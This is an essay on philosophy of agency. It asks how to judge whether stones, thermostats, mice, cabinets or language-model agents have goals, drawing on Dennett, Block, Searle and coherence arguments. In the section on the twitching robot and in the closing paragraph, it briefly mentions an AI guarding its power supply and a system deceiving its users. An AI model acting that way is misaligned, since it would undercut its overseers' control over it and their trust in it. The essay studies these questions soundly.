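# How to Tell Whether a Person, an Organisation or an AI System Is an Agent

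## What it means to say that a system has goals

In philosophy, economics and research on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues goals. People are the standard example, but scholars also apply the word to animals, firms, states and computer programs. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) adopts an earlier description of agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He defines entities, actions and perceptions mathematically but leaves the pursuit of goals, the hardest part of the description, undefined. The word "agent" also has uses that have little to do with pursuing goals. An estate agent is somebody's representative, and software companies sell products called "agents", which may or may not pursue goals.

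Six cases cover most of the range. A stone falls to the ground. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches a heater on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. A mouse in a maze heads for a piece of cheese. A shopper fills a basket every week on a fixed budget. A three-party cabinet votes on whether to spend a surplus on tax cuts, hospitals or debt. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives a request to repair faulty software.

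We can describe all six as wanting something. Almost everyone would call this a figure of speech for the stone and a plain fact for the shopper. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a reason for treating it as a figure of speech for the stone. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. The thermostat is less clear-cut, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper takes both examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires.

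First impressions are a poor guide to the harder cases because people readily see goals in things that move. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by shifting pieces of cardboard slightly between exposures. It shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed the film to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 reported the actions of living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. A second group of 36 was told to treat the figures as persons, so it means little that they did, but their agreement on the details is striking. All but one described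 the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully or something similar.

The cardboard shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no goals. Heider and Simmel wanted to find which features of the motion produce a given interpretation, not whether that interpretation was correct. They suggested, for example, that viewers see a fight when one figure strikes another with a sudden impact. Agreement among 33 people is therefore evidence about those features and about human perception, but not about the triangles. Goal words can still be an efficient way to describe movement when there is no goal. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" and "fight" in their own summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

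With large organisations the mistake tends to run the other way. A cabinet has no face, and no body that heads towards anything. Its behaviour consists of votes, budgets and letters spread over months, and an observer who watches one minister at a time could easily miss a pattern that stands out in the record of decisions. (There may also be no pattern, only three parties taking turns to outvote one another.)

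Biologists face the same uncertainty. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) points out that the leading twentieth-century writers on goals in nature assumed they knew which processes have goals, and tested their definitions against those cases. Alternatively, people may be projecting goals onto the living world. If so, goal talk might be a bias that science should get rid of, or it might be literally false but still useful for making discoveries.

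### The vocabulary, applied to the mouse

An *outcome* is a state of affairs that may result from what a system does. The mouse might get the cheese, get some seeds, or end up still hungry in a dead end. A *goal* is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, and towards which the behaviour adjusts when something gets in the way. A *belief* is a state of the mouse that represents how things are and guides what it does. For example, the mouse may believe that the cheese is in the left arm of the maze. If the experimenter has moved the cheese, the mouse that runs left still has the same goal, but its belief is false, and someone who knew only where the cheese was would misread its behaviour.

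A *preference* ranks one outcome above another, such as cheese above seeds. A *policy* describes what a system does, or how likely it is to do it, in every situation. Orseau and colleagues define it formally as a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything the system has observed and done so far. For example, the mouse's policy might include turning left with probability 0.9 when it is at the junction and smells cheese from the left. A goal is a hypothesis about why the system has that policy, and is not part of the policy itself.

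A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those ranked higher. The mouse's utility function might assign 1 to cheese, 0.4 to seeds and 0 to finding nothing. Only the order of these numbers matters when the mouse can be sure of what it will find, but their size also matters when chance is involved. If the left arm holds cheese half the time and nothing otherwise, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A right arm that always holds seeds has an expected utility of 0.4, so a mouse with this utility function goes left. If seeds were assigned 0.6 instead, the mouse would go right, although it would still rank the three outcomes in the same order.

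A goal is also different from a function, in the biologist's sense of what a trait is for. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton move mainly in response to light, so their goal is a steady level of light. Natural selection probably favoured the habit for a benefit that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. A machine's goal can likewise differ from what its designer intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, recalls an old example of a weapon whose workings direct it at innocent people, although its designer never intended this.

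### Goal-directedness and coherence

Discussions of agency often group two properties together. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about certain outcomes explains its behaviour. *Coherence* is the degree to which its choices are consistent with one stable ranking of outcomes. A system can have much of one property and little of the other.

If a mouse gets to whatever food is in a maze from any starting point, and goes round or over any obstacle the experimenter puts in its way, that is strong evidence that it is goal-directed. Its preferences among foods could still be incoherent. If it were offered foods in pairs, it might pick cheese over seeds, seeds over chocolate, and chocolate over cheese, and no single ranking produces those three choices.

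Conversely, a system can choose consistently without having a goal. A price-comparison program that puts the cheapest item at the top of any list it receives makes choices that fit one ranking perfectly. But if the cheapest item is out of stock, the program does not look for another shop, and if somebody deletes the list, it does not try to recover the list. It sorts what it receives, but does not adjust its behaviour to bring about any outcome in the world.

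Having goals is different from being intelligent, conscious, morally responsible or a legal agent. Intelligence is how well a system solves problems across different settings, and a thermostat that counts as having a goal still has almost none. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and a mouse's route through a maze does not settle whether there is. Moral responsibility depends on whether praise or blame is fitting, and hardly anyone blames a mouse for taking cheese. Legal agency is the power to act on another's behalf, which a person can hold while pursuing goals very different from the client's.

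### Purpose as correction by feedback

How goals could have any place in science is an old puzzle, since causes lie in the past, while a goal lies in the future, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* explains. The best-known mechanical answer came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew from an attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned the idea into a general account of purpose.

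Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, define behaviour broadly, as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that this definition would count a still object as behaving if things moved around it. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, behaviour is purposeful when one may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, even though its maker had a purpose, because there is no final state towards which the hands move. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because the torpedo uses negative feedback. At each moment, the gap between the torpedo and the target controls what the torpedo does next, so it corrects its errors. This resolves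 the puzzle of how a future goal could guide present behaviour, since the torpedo is steered by its present error and not by a future hit. Rosenblueth and colleagues also noted that a more capable pursuer acts on a forecast, as a cat does when it runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

They held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need feedback of this kind, and that reaching a goal takes "some signals from the goal" at some time. This account has trouble when the target is missing, because nothing is there to send a signal. Explorers spent years looking for El Dorado, a city of gold that did not exist, and a mouse will search a maze after somebody has removed the cheese. Such searches are very clear cases of pursuing a goal, yet the distance to a missing target cannot control them.

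Later writers in this tradition relied less on signals and more on the pattern of behaviour. Tugby describes the two marks they settled on. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise have stopped it. Failure is still a problem for this view. In an example Tugby takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears. The cat has caught nothing by any route, and its crouching would fit a hope of catching a bird just as well.

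Tugby thinks the best repair for a behavioural definition of goals is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out, but he shows how this goes wrong. Perhaps the owner would have put down some salmon just then and the cat would have lost interest in the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Perhaps the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, had there been one, though it wasn't waiting for cream. Adding "unless something interferes" helps only if one can say what counts as interference without defining it as "whatever keeps the cat from its goal".

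Another solution is to locate the goal in a representation inside the system. The explorers had an idea of the golden city, and that idea guided their search. This is surely right for people, but it is much less clear for simple systems. The thermostat's dial might just count as a representation of 20 degrees. Some biologists and philosophers also consider a tadpole's development into a frog goal-directed, but the tadpole has nothing in it much like a desire to be a frog.

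Tests of plasticity and persistence also attribute goals to systems that have none. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives the example of a marble in a bowl, which passes both tests because it comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point on the side and rolls back if someone knocks it away. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that several independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with a steel pendulum that hangs above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob back to its resting place, but the pendulum still has no goal. He attributes the failure to the attempt to define goals without reference to value. A less demanding solution for someone testing a system is to ask whether attributing a goal to it improves prediction, as Orseau and colleagues do with the stone. Gravity and the shape of the bowl already predict the marble's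 path, so saying that it "seeks the bottom" adds nothing to the prediction.

Judging whether a system has a goal usually requires observing it more than once, to see what it does when the target moves, when its usual route is blocked or when something else worth having becomes available. It also requires checking whether a simpler rule would have predicted the same behaviour.

### What a language model is, and how it comes to act

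A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting many billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. To produce a reply, other software picks a fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The developers then train the model further, using people's ratings of answers and tasks with results that a computer can check, until the text reads like the work of a helpful assistant. That assistant is a character presented by the text, and it may profess a goal that the model's output does not serve.

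A language model is very nearly an explicit policy in the sense above, since it takes the text so far and returns probabilities for the next fragment. A model that only answers a question gets no feedback on its answer's effects in the world, so in that respect its reply is more like a gunshot than a homing torpedo.

To build a system that acts, developers wrap the model in more software. Some of this software supplies tools by treating certain strings in the model's output as commands and carrying them out, so that the model's text can start a web search, run a program or send a message. Some of it supplies memory by storing notes and earlier results and putting them back into the model's input. All of it runs in a loop. In the repair case, the model outputs a change to the faulty program, the software applies the change, runs a set of checks and adds the error message to the input, and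 the model then outputs a different change. This is feedback in the 1943 sense, with the failed checks as the margin of error.

The loop makes it possible for the system to pursue a goal, but it doesn't determine which goal, if any, the system pursues. The system might be aiming at a program that works, a program that passes the checks, or a satisfied user. Or it might be reproducing the sequence of moves that programmers make in its training text. All four hypotheses predict the same behaviour on an easy repair, so an observer can't tell which is right, the same problem Scheffler had with his cat.

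### The order of work

To find out whether a system has a goal, an investigator must first decide what would count as having one. The standard might be a certain kind of inner state, or only behaviour that a goal predicts well. The investigator then states a hypothesis that names the system, the actions open to it and the outcome it supposedly pursues. The hypothesis must be narrow enough that some behaviour would refute it, because any behaviour can be described loosely enough to serve some goal. For the mouse, "it is after the cheese in this maze" is specific enough.

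The investigator then checks whether the goal of reaching the cheese predicts the mouse's turns better than a rule such as "always go left", whether the mouse's choices between cheese, seeds and chocolate fit one ranking, and whether it does the same the next day and in a longer maze. These tests change little about the situation, and a mouse acting from habit could pass all of them. The investigator therefore also intervenes, by moving the cheese, blocking the usual path or making the cheese worthless to the mouse, and where possible looks at what goes on inside the animal while it runs. The final judgement will usually be a matter of degree, and it holds for a particular goal over the range of situations tested.

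## Choosing a standard for having goals

Two investigators could agree about every turn a mouse took on its way to some cheese and still disagree about whether it had a goal, because they apply different standards. Under the *predictive standard*, the mouse has a goal if treating it as a cheese-seeker predicts what it does, and does so more simply than other descriptions. The *representational standard* requires that something inside the mouse repres ​ent getting the cheese and make it run. Philosophers have defended both standards for decades, and the choice between them determines what evidence an investigator has to collect.

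### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The predictive standard comes mainly from Daniel Dennett, who introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971) with the example of playing chess against a computer. The human player has three ways to predict the computer's next move.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a chess computer predicts its move from the laws of nature. If they knew the state of every component, they could trace the energy of the input through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, and people mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when it has broken down or is unplugged. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores what the parts are made of and predicts the move from what they are for. A player with a copy of the program can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at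 the machine's move, provided nothing malfunctions. But even in 1971, Dennett thought the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player assumes that the machine has goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and information, such as where the pieces stand, and that the rules constrain it. The player then works out the most rational move and predicts that the machine will make it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the general method. The predictor treats the system as rational, attributes to it the beliefs it ought to have given its surroundings and history, and the desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires if those beliefs are true. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which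 way it will go without having read any maze experiments.

The prediction is often imprecise. In a typical chess position the rules allow many moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so the stance narrows the options without identifying the move the program will make. It also fails when the program has a flaw, because it assumes the program is well designed.

Dennett's claim about what this success means became stronger over the decade. In 1971 he held only that we can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that the calculation comes out the same whatever we call them. By 1981 he held that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being one.

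An obvious objection is that the strategy works on everything. Dennett raises it himself with the lectern in his lecture room. We could treat the lectern as a rational being that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays. He answers that we already knew it would stay and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the strategy gave us no new predictive power. The same is true of saying that a thrown stone "wants" to reach the ground. The predictive standard therefore requires that the predictions come true and that attributing goals lets us predict something we couldn't predict from a plainer description.

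### Real patterns, and more than one of them

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain what it means for goals to be objectively real if the only evidence for them is successful prediction. His model is six frames of 900 dots each. A program printed every frame as rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white dots, then added random noise, from very little in one frame to enough to hide the pattern in another. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the pattern and a list of exceptions takes far fewer bits when the frame is nearly clean. The list gets longer as the noise increases, and in the noisiest frame the rule saves nothing.

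According to information theory, if noise flips each dot with probability *p*, the best possible code for the exceptions needs about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits on average, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). That is about 73 bits with 1 per cent noise, about 730 with 25 per cent, and the full 900 with 50 per cent, when the code saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

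To get from dots to goals, he uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. One rule determines every step. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. In principle, moving shapes in this grid could form a general-purpose computer of some ten trillion cells, and that computer could play chess. An observer who applied the rule to every cell would predict the grid perfectly, but would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict its next move with far less computation, by working out the best move for White. That prediction would sometimes be wrong, either because the program plays imperfectly or because stray debris drifts in and breaks the machine. Nothing in this world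 is hidden, so the chess player must be a pattern in the cells, and the pattern was there before the observer noticed it.

Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that the same data can contain more than one such pattern. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have an account of what a woman, Ella, believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree. Where they differ, sometimes Brown predicts correctly and sometimes Jones does, and each dismisses their own wrong predictions as noise. Even if only Brown foresees that Ella will kill herself, Jones's account may predict her behaviour as well over the long run. Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs and desires.

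For the three-party cabinet, "it wants to hold the coalition together" and "it wants to win the next election" will predict most of the same votes, and a single budget on which they differ shouldn't decide between them. But an account that can be kept only by making ever more far-fetched excuses for its failures is simply wrong. In 1981 Dennett also thought that radically different readings of the same human being were a negligible problem in practice, because people are so complex that few readings fit. The problem is worst for simple systems. The control unit of a thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about its workings ties it to temperature.

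Dennett's position is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable in a certain way. Dennett reports that Donald Davidson compared two interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which are different ways of recording the same facts. Dennett thinks this understates the problem, because Brown and Jones make different bets, whereas switching temperature scales would never change a bet. In his 1974 essay "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings would make the best sense of him. Lewis also took beliefs and desires to be inner states with typical causes and effects, so he belongs partly to the other camp. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, quotes a definition by Robert Stalnaker that explains why interpretationists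 attribute beliefs and desires together. On this definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A mouse that runs once to an empty arm of the maze might want cheese and falsely believe it is there, or might want to be in that arm and have a true belief about how to get there.

### Goals as inner states that cause action

Jerry Fodor thought of beliefs and desires as things in the head, written in a sentence-like code he called the language of thought. As Dennett describes the view, the pattern we see in people's behaviour reveals beliefs only if the same pattern exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. By this representational standard, a system has a goal only if a state inside it represents the outcome and causes the behaviour because of what it represents. A growth target printed in a cabinet's programme represents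 an outcome, but if it never affects how the cabinet votes, the cabinet isn't pursuing it.

Fred Dretske's account of what makes an inner state *about* cheese, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, starts from information. Smoke carries information about fire, and a state carries the information that there is cheese on the left if, given that state and the right background conditions, the probability of cheese on the left is 1. On this definition alone, a state could never be wrong about the cheese, because it would carry the information only when the cheese was there. Dretske therefore ties what a state represents to the information it carried at the end of a learning period. If the mouse learned its maze while the smell came with cheese, the state still represents cheese on the left when somebody later puts the smell there without the cheese.

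A related family of theories, *teleosemantics*, uses the biologist's notion of function to explain what a state is about. On this view, a state represents food if evolution, or some process like it, favoured the state for keeping track of food. Using functions in this way doesn't make them goals.

Having a goal also requires more than representing the world. A map represents a town but has no goals. The mouse needs one state that represents where the cheese is, and another that represents getting the cheese and causes the mouse to move.

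Dennett separates the claim that people's behaviour shows the pattern from the claim that a matching pattern in the brain produces it. He considers the first established beyond doubt and the second a good bet. The argument for the second is that small increases in what a system must handle, say ten per cent more inputs, tend to multiply its internal complexity. A finite brain that copes with endless new situations must therefore use some compact system of representation, and language is the only model of one that we have. But an untidy process can also produce a clean pattern. Dennett made a second set of frames by starting from a blurred spread of dots and repeatedly changing small groups of neighbouring dots to their majority colour. Sharp bars emerged that look much like the first set, although no step specified alternating blocks of ten. So finding no sentence about cheese inside the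 mouse would not show that the pattern in its behaviour was an illusion.

### Block's table and Searle's lawn

The hardest case for the predictive standard is a machine whose behaviour is perfect but whose internal processing is trivial. Block uses such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to defend the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Suppose that programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It answers as well as a person would, although the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

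Block's example is about intelligence, but a similar one works for goals. Imagine a table that pairs every possible chess position with the move a strong player would make. We can use the intentional stance to predict the table's moves about as well as the strong player's, and with far less work than reading the entries would take. Read literally, the predictive standard therefore implies that the table has the goal of winning, while the representational standard implies that it doesn't, because the table contains only positions paired with moves and no state that represents winning and drives the choice.

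One reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. If there are a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, a table for thirty turns must cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett's point about exploding complexity applies here too. Any real system that behaves sensibly across a very wide range of situations must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers, so its varied behaviour is evidence about what happens inside it.

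This is sound practical advice, but it doesn't answer Block's main point. He needs only a conceivable machine to show that having a goal differs from behaving as if one had it. The reply also doesn't help with narrow tests. A two-row table is enough to solve a maze with one junction and two possible smells, and a real animal or program could easily contain one. The remedy is to test the system in situations for which it can't have stored the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training games began with only three of the four possible opening moves, yet it played just as well in games that began with the fourth. This rules out the explanation that it had memorised whole games, though not every kind of shortcut.

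In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, John Searle distinguishes intrinsic features of the world, which exist whatever anyone thinks, from features that exist only relative to observers. A coin's mass is intrinsic, but its value in a shop depends on observers. Similarly, a thirsty person really is thirsty, while a lawn in a dry week is only "as if" thirsty. Searle argues that if as-if goals were enough for having a mind, everything would have one, including water flowing downhill. He would put a chess computer's desire to win in the same class as the lawn's thirst.

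Dennett thinks that trying to separate real believers from things that only act as if they have beliefs would either go on forever or end with an arbitrary ruling. He imagines improving a thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He lets it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to interpret the machine's inner states as being about anything except heating this particular room. By the end we would say that it has beliefs about heat, but there was no "magic moment" when as-if beliefs became real ones.

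This deals with the lawn and the water, where talk of thirst or trying predicts nothing that a plainer description doesn't. It also requires anyone who calls the final machine's goals "as-if" to say what the machine lacks. It doesn't show that the machine lacks nothing, because a gradual change can still be a large one, as when a child becomes an adult. Searle ties genuine mental states to consciousness, so an investigator who accepts his answer has to determine whether a system is conscious, which is harder than determining whether it has goals. Block's objection is more useful because it concerns the process that produces the behaviour, which an investigator can examine.

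### Does a better-informed observer make the goals vanish?

If a system has goals when attributing them helps to predict its behaviour, then whether it has goals might seem to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by saying that it wants the room warm. Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett that Martians might understand us as the engineer understands the thermostat. If they could predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of particles, without thinking about what anybody wants, it would seem to follow that, for them, we have no goals.

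Dennett had invited the objection in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. In 1981 he answered that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it would succeed is a matter of fact. He has the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They predict the exact motion of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibration of his vocal cords, yet they miss that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, or that a different broker could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. These possible events have almost nothing in common physically, but each is an order for 500 shares, and someone who can't see that has missed something true about the world.

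He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They hear Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and ask him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but has to calculate every junction and near-collision on the way, and can't understand how the Earthling managed with so little information. If the traffic had been different, the Martian would have had to recalculate, but the Earthling's prediction would have stayed the same.

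The reply shows that the pattern doesn't disappear when someone has no need of it. But it also weakens Dennett's reason for dismissing the lectern. He dismissed it because *we* learn nothing by treating it as rational, and the Martians learn nothing by treating us that way. To keep the stockbroker and exclude the lectern, the test has to compare descriptions instead of observers. A system passes if a description that mentions a goal covers what it does, and what it would do if things were different, more compactly than the best description that doesn't. The lectern fails because "It stays where it is" can hardly be improved on. The stockbroker passes because a description without a goal would have to list all the ways to order shares, and that list would never end. The 1991 idea of measuring the length of a description points towards this comparison, which researchers have since formalised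 in several ways.

Observers may still differ in how many errors they will accept for a short description, and Dennett is content to let that depend on their purposes. Not everyone thinks that patterns determine what exists. Wallace (2024), who applied Dennett's idea to the relation between particles and larger-scale objects in physics, argued that it gives only part of the answer there.

### What each standard asks for

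An investigator who adopts the predictive standard needs to observe a lot of behaviour, in situations varied enough that a small lookup table could not reproduce it. The investigator also needs to make predictions in advance and check that they are more accurate than those of a model that doesn't attribute goals. What goes on inside the system matters only if it improves the predictions. The representational standard requires all the same observations, because a state that never affects behaviour is not a goal. It also requires an inner state that might be the goal, evidence that this state represents the outcome, and evidence that the behaviour changes when the state does. On Dretske's view or a teleosemantic one, the investigator also needs the history of learning or selection.

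The stone has no goal by either standard, and the shopper ordinarily has several by both. The mouse probably meets both standards, but its behaviour alone can't establish that it meets the representational one. The thermostat is a borderline case under both.

The two standards differ most clearly in the case of the cabinet. The goal of holding the coalition together might fit its votes better than any account of the separate ministers' aims does, and that is enough to meet the predictive standard. A follower of Fodor would ask where that goal is represented. If each minister wants only to keep a seat, it may not be in any minister's head. It could be in a written coalition agreement that ministers consult before they vote, but then one has to decide whether a document can count as an inner state of the cabinet.

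The standards divide differently over language models. Goldstein and Levinstein find that programs fit the predictive standard quite naturally when they plan a piece of software, run checks and revise the plan if it fails. Their doubts are that the user supplies the goal, that each session starts from nothing, and that a small change in the wording of a request can change the behaviour a great deal. The first doubt is weak, since an employee's goals at work also come from someone else. As for the second, stored notes can carry a task from one session to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein rightly treat the sensitivity to wording as the most serious doubt, because a goal that disappears when someone rephrases the request is of little use for predicting behaviour.

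Goldstein and Levinstein argue that these models have inner states that represent the world, partly because experiments have read such states off and altered them. Most of this evidence concerns how things are, such as which squares on an Othello board are occupied, so it resembles evidence for beliefs more than evidence for goals. They leave open whether any of these states functions as a desire, but they expect the representational question to become the easier one. Researchers can inspect and change every number inside a language model, although they still have to work out what the numbers represent. They have no such access to the brain of a shopper or a mouse.

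## Deciding which system, actions and outcomes to test

By either standard, the claim that something has a goal means that a particular system uses its actions to bring about a particular outcome. An investigator who doesn't specify all three can make the claim fit any behaviour, so a good fit is not evidence for it.

### A robot that twitches

The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this point with a robot that only twitches. It isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, which might lead it to guard its power supply. Suppose that a random number generator drives its motor, and that once a second for three seconds it jerks one step to the left or right. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, and the robot happens to go left, right, right. We can then define a utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven. The robot has maximised this function, since no other behaviour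 would have scored more. If it had gone right, right, left, we would have assigned the 1 to that history instead.

The trick also works for a complete policy. A utility function can give the system one point for each step at which it takes an action its policy could produce given the history so far, and zero otherwise. Over 100 steps, the system is certain to get the maximum score of 100. Every policy therefore maximises some utility function. This is the *triviality problem*, and Shah concluded from it that a system may maximise a utility function without having any goal. Katja Grace accepts the point in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), but argues that systems with preferences face some pressure to become more coherent.

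The construction assumes that outcomes may include the system's own actions. Suppose instead that only the robot's final position counts. The moves left, right, right take it one step to the right of where it began. After a single run we can still say that its goal was to end there, so excluding actions from the outcomes is not enough if we watch only once. Now suppose we start the robot at different points along a line and it makes the same three moves each time. From position 0 it ends at 1, although it could have reached 3. From position 2 it ends at 3, although it could have reached 1. If the robot knows where its moves take it, a utility function that fits both runs must rate 1 at least as high as 3, and 3 at least as high as 1, so the two must be equal. More starting points extend the argument to every position within reach. Only a function that gives all these positions the same number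 fits every run, and a system indifferent between all outcomes has no goal. The investigator must therefore also require that the goal rank some outcomes above others.

This remedy excludes real goals that are about actions. A minister who votes against a tax cut that is certain to pass may care only about how she voted. The restriction is also too vague, because actions leave traces in the world. If the robot scratches the floor each time it twitches, the scratches form a record of every twitch, and a goal about the state of the floor can again be made to fit whatever the robot did. The investigator therefore has to say which features of the world count.

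### How finely to describe an outcome

Even ordinary outcomes are hard to specify, because describing them in enough detail can remove any apparent inconsistency in preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, the philosopher John Broome (1993) used this fact against a view that descends from David Hume. Humeans believe that no single preference can be irrational, and moderate Humeans add that some patterns of preferences are.

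*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses at length Broome's example of a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. No ranking of the three outcomes fits these preferences. But Maurice can explain that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, and that it would be cowardly to stay at home when someone has offered him the mountains. If we split "home" into two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without, his preferences do form a ranking. From best to worst, it is home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

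Unfortunately, the same move works for anybody. In Filipović's example, Herb buys shares and cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of certain shares when they appear next to certain others. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become consistent too. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can claim that A-instead-of-B and A-instead-of-C are different options. If we allow every such split, no set of choices can be inconsistent.

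Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice is such a difference, but being next to Volkswagen on a list presumably isn't. Filipović objects that this rule gives no answer in cases between these two. Suppose Maurice would stay home and watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. We can't tell whether feeling silly justifies splitting the outcome unless we already know whether it is rational for him to care about it. Filipović would give up the finer descriptions and accept that rationality requires consistency in some areas of life but not in others.

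Somebody who tests for goals can be less ambitious. Dreier notes in *Rational preference* (1996) that "utility" and "preference" have no single agreed meaning in decision theory, and that how to interpret them depends on what one wants to use the theory for. If the purpose is prediction, splitting an outcome in two should help predict Maurice's other choices, whether or not he ought to mind being a coward. A man who minds cowardice should also find it hard to refuse a dare to jump from the high diving board. Herb's dislike of Fiat-next-to-Volkswagen predicts only the choice it was invented to explain. This approach requires separate evidence for every split, which may be slow to collect for a mouse or a cabinet.

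### Preferring simple utility functions

Another remedy allows any utility function but penalises complicated ones. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the twitching robot maximises a utility function but denies that treating it as a maximiser is a good way to predict it. Fernandez imagines sending somebody a program that predicts the robot. One program prints "twitch" repeatedly. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility. Its utility function gives 1 to whatever the robot in fact brings about. This second program is longer and no more accurate, and it can't predict anything in advance because nobody can fill in its utility function until the robot has moved. He proposes that behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program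 that predicts it works by modelling the system as a maximiser.

This is the comparison of descriptions that the Martian objection led to, and it handles the robot well, but its verdict depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the difference in length between two programs by no more than a fixed amount, as Fernandez says, but that amount can be large. It may not matter for a chess program with thousands of recorded games, but it could decide the answer for a thermostat, whose behaviour fits in a line of code under either description. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so in practice an investigator compares the few that somebody has thought of.

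Fernandez also offers a looser version, on which a system seems goal-directed *to you* if treating it as a maximiser is the best way for you to predict it, given your time and knowledge. Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. The version about shortest programs avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on who is predicting. Another reader objected that to find out whether a system is best modelled as a maximiser, we have to work out its behaviour and compare it with what a range of maximisers would do. Somebody who can do that could often answer the question they care about, such as whether the system will deceive them, without mentioning maximisers.

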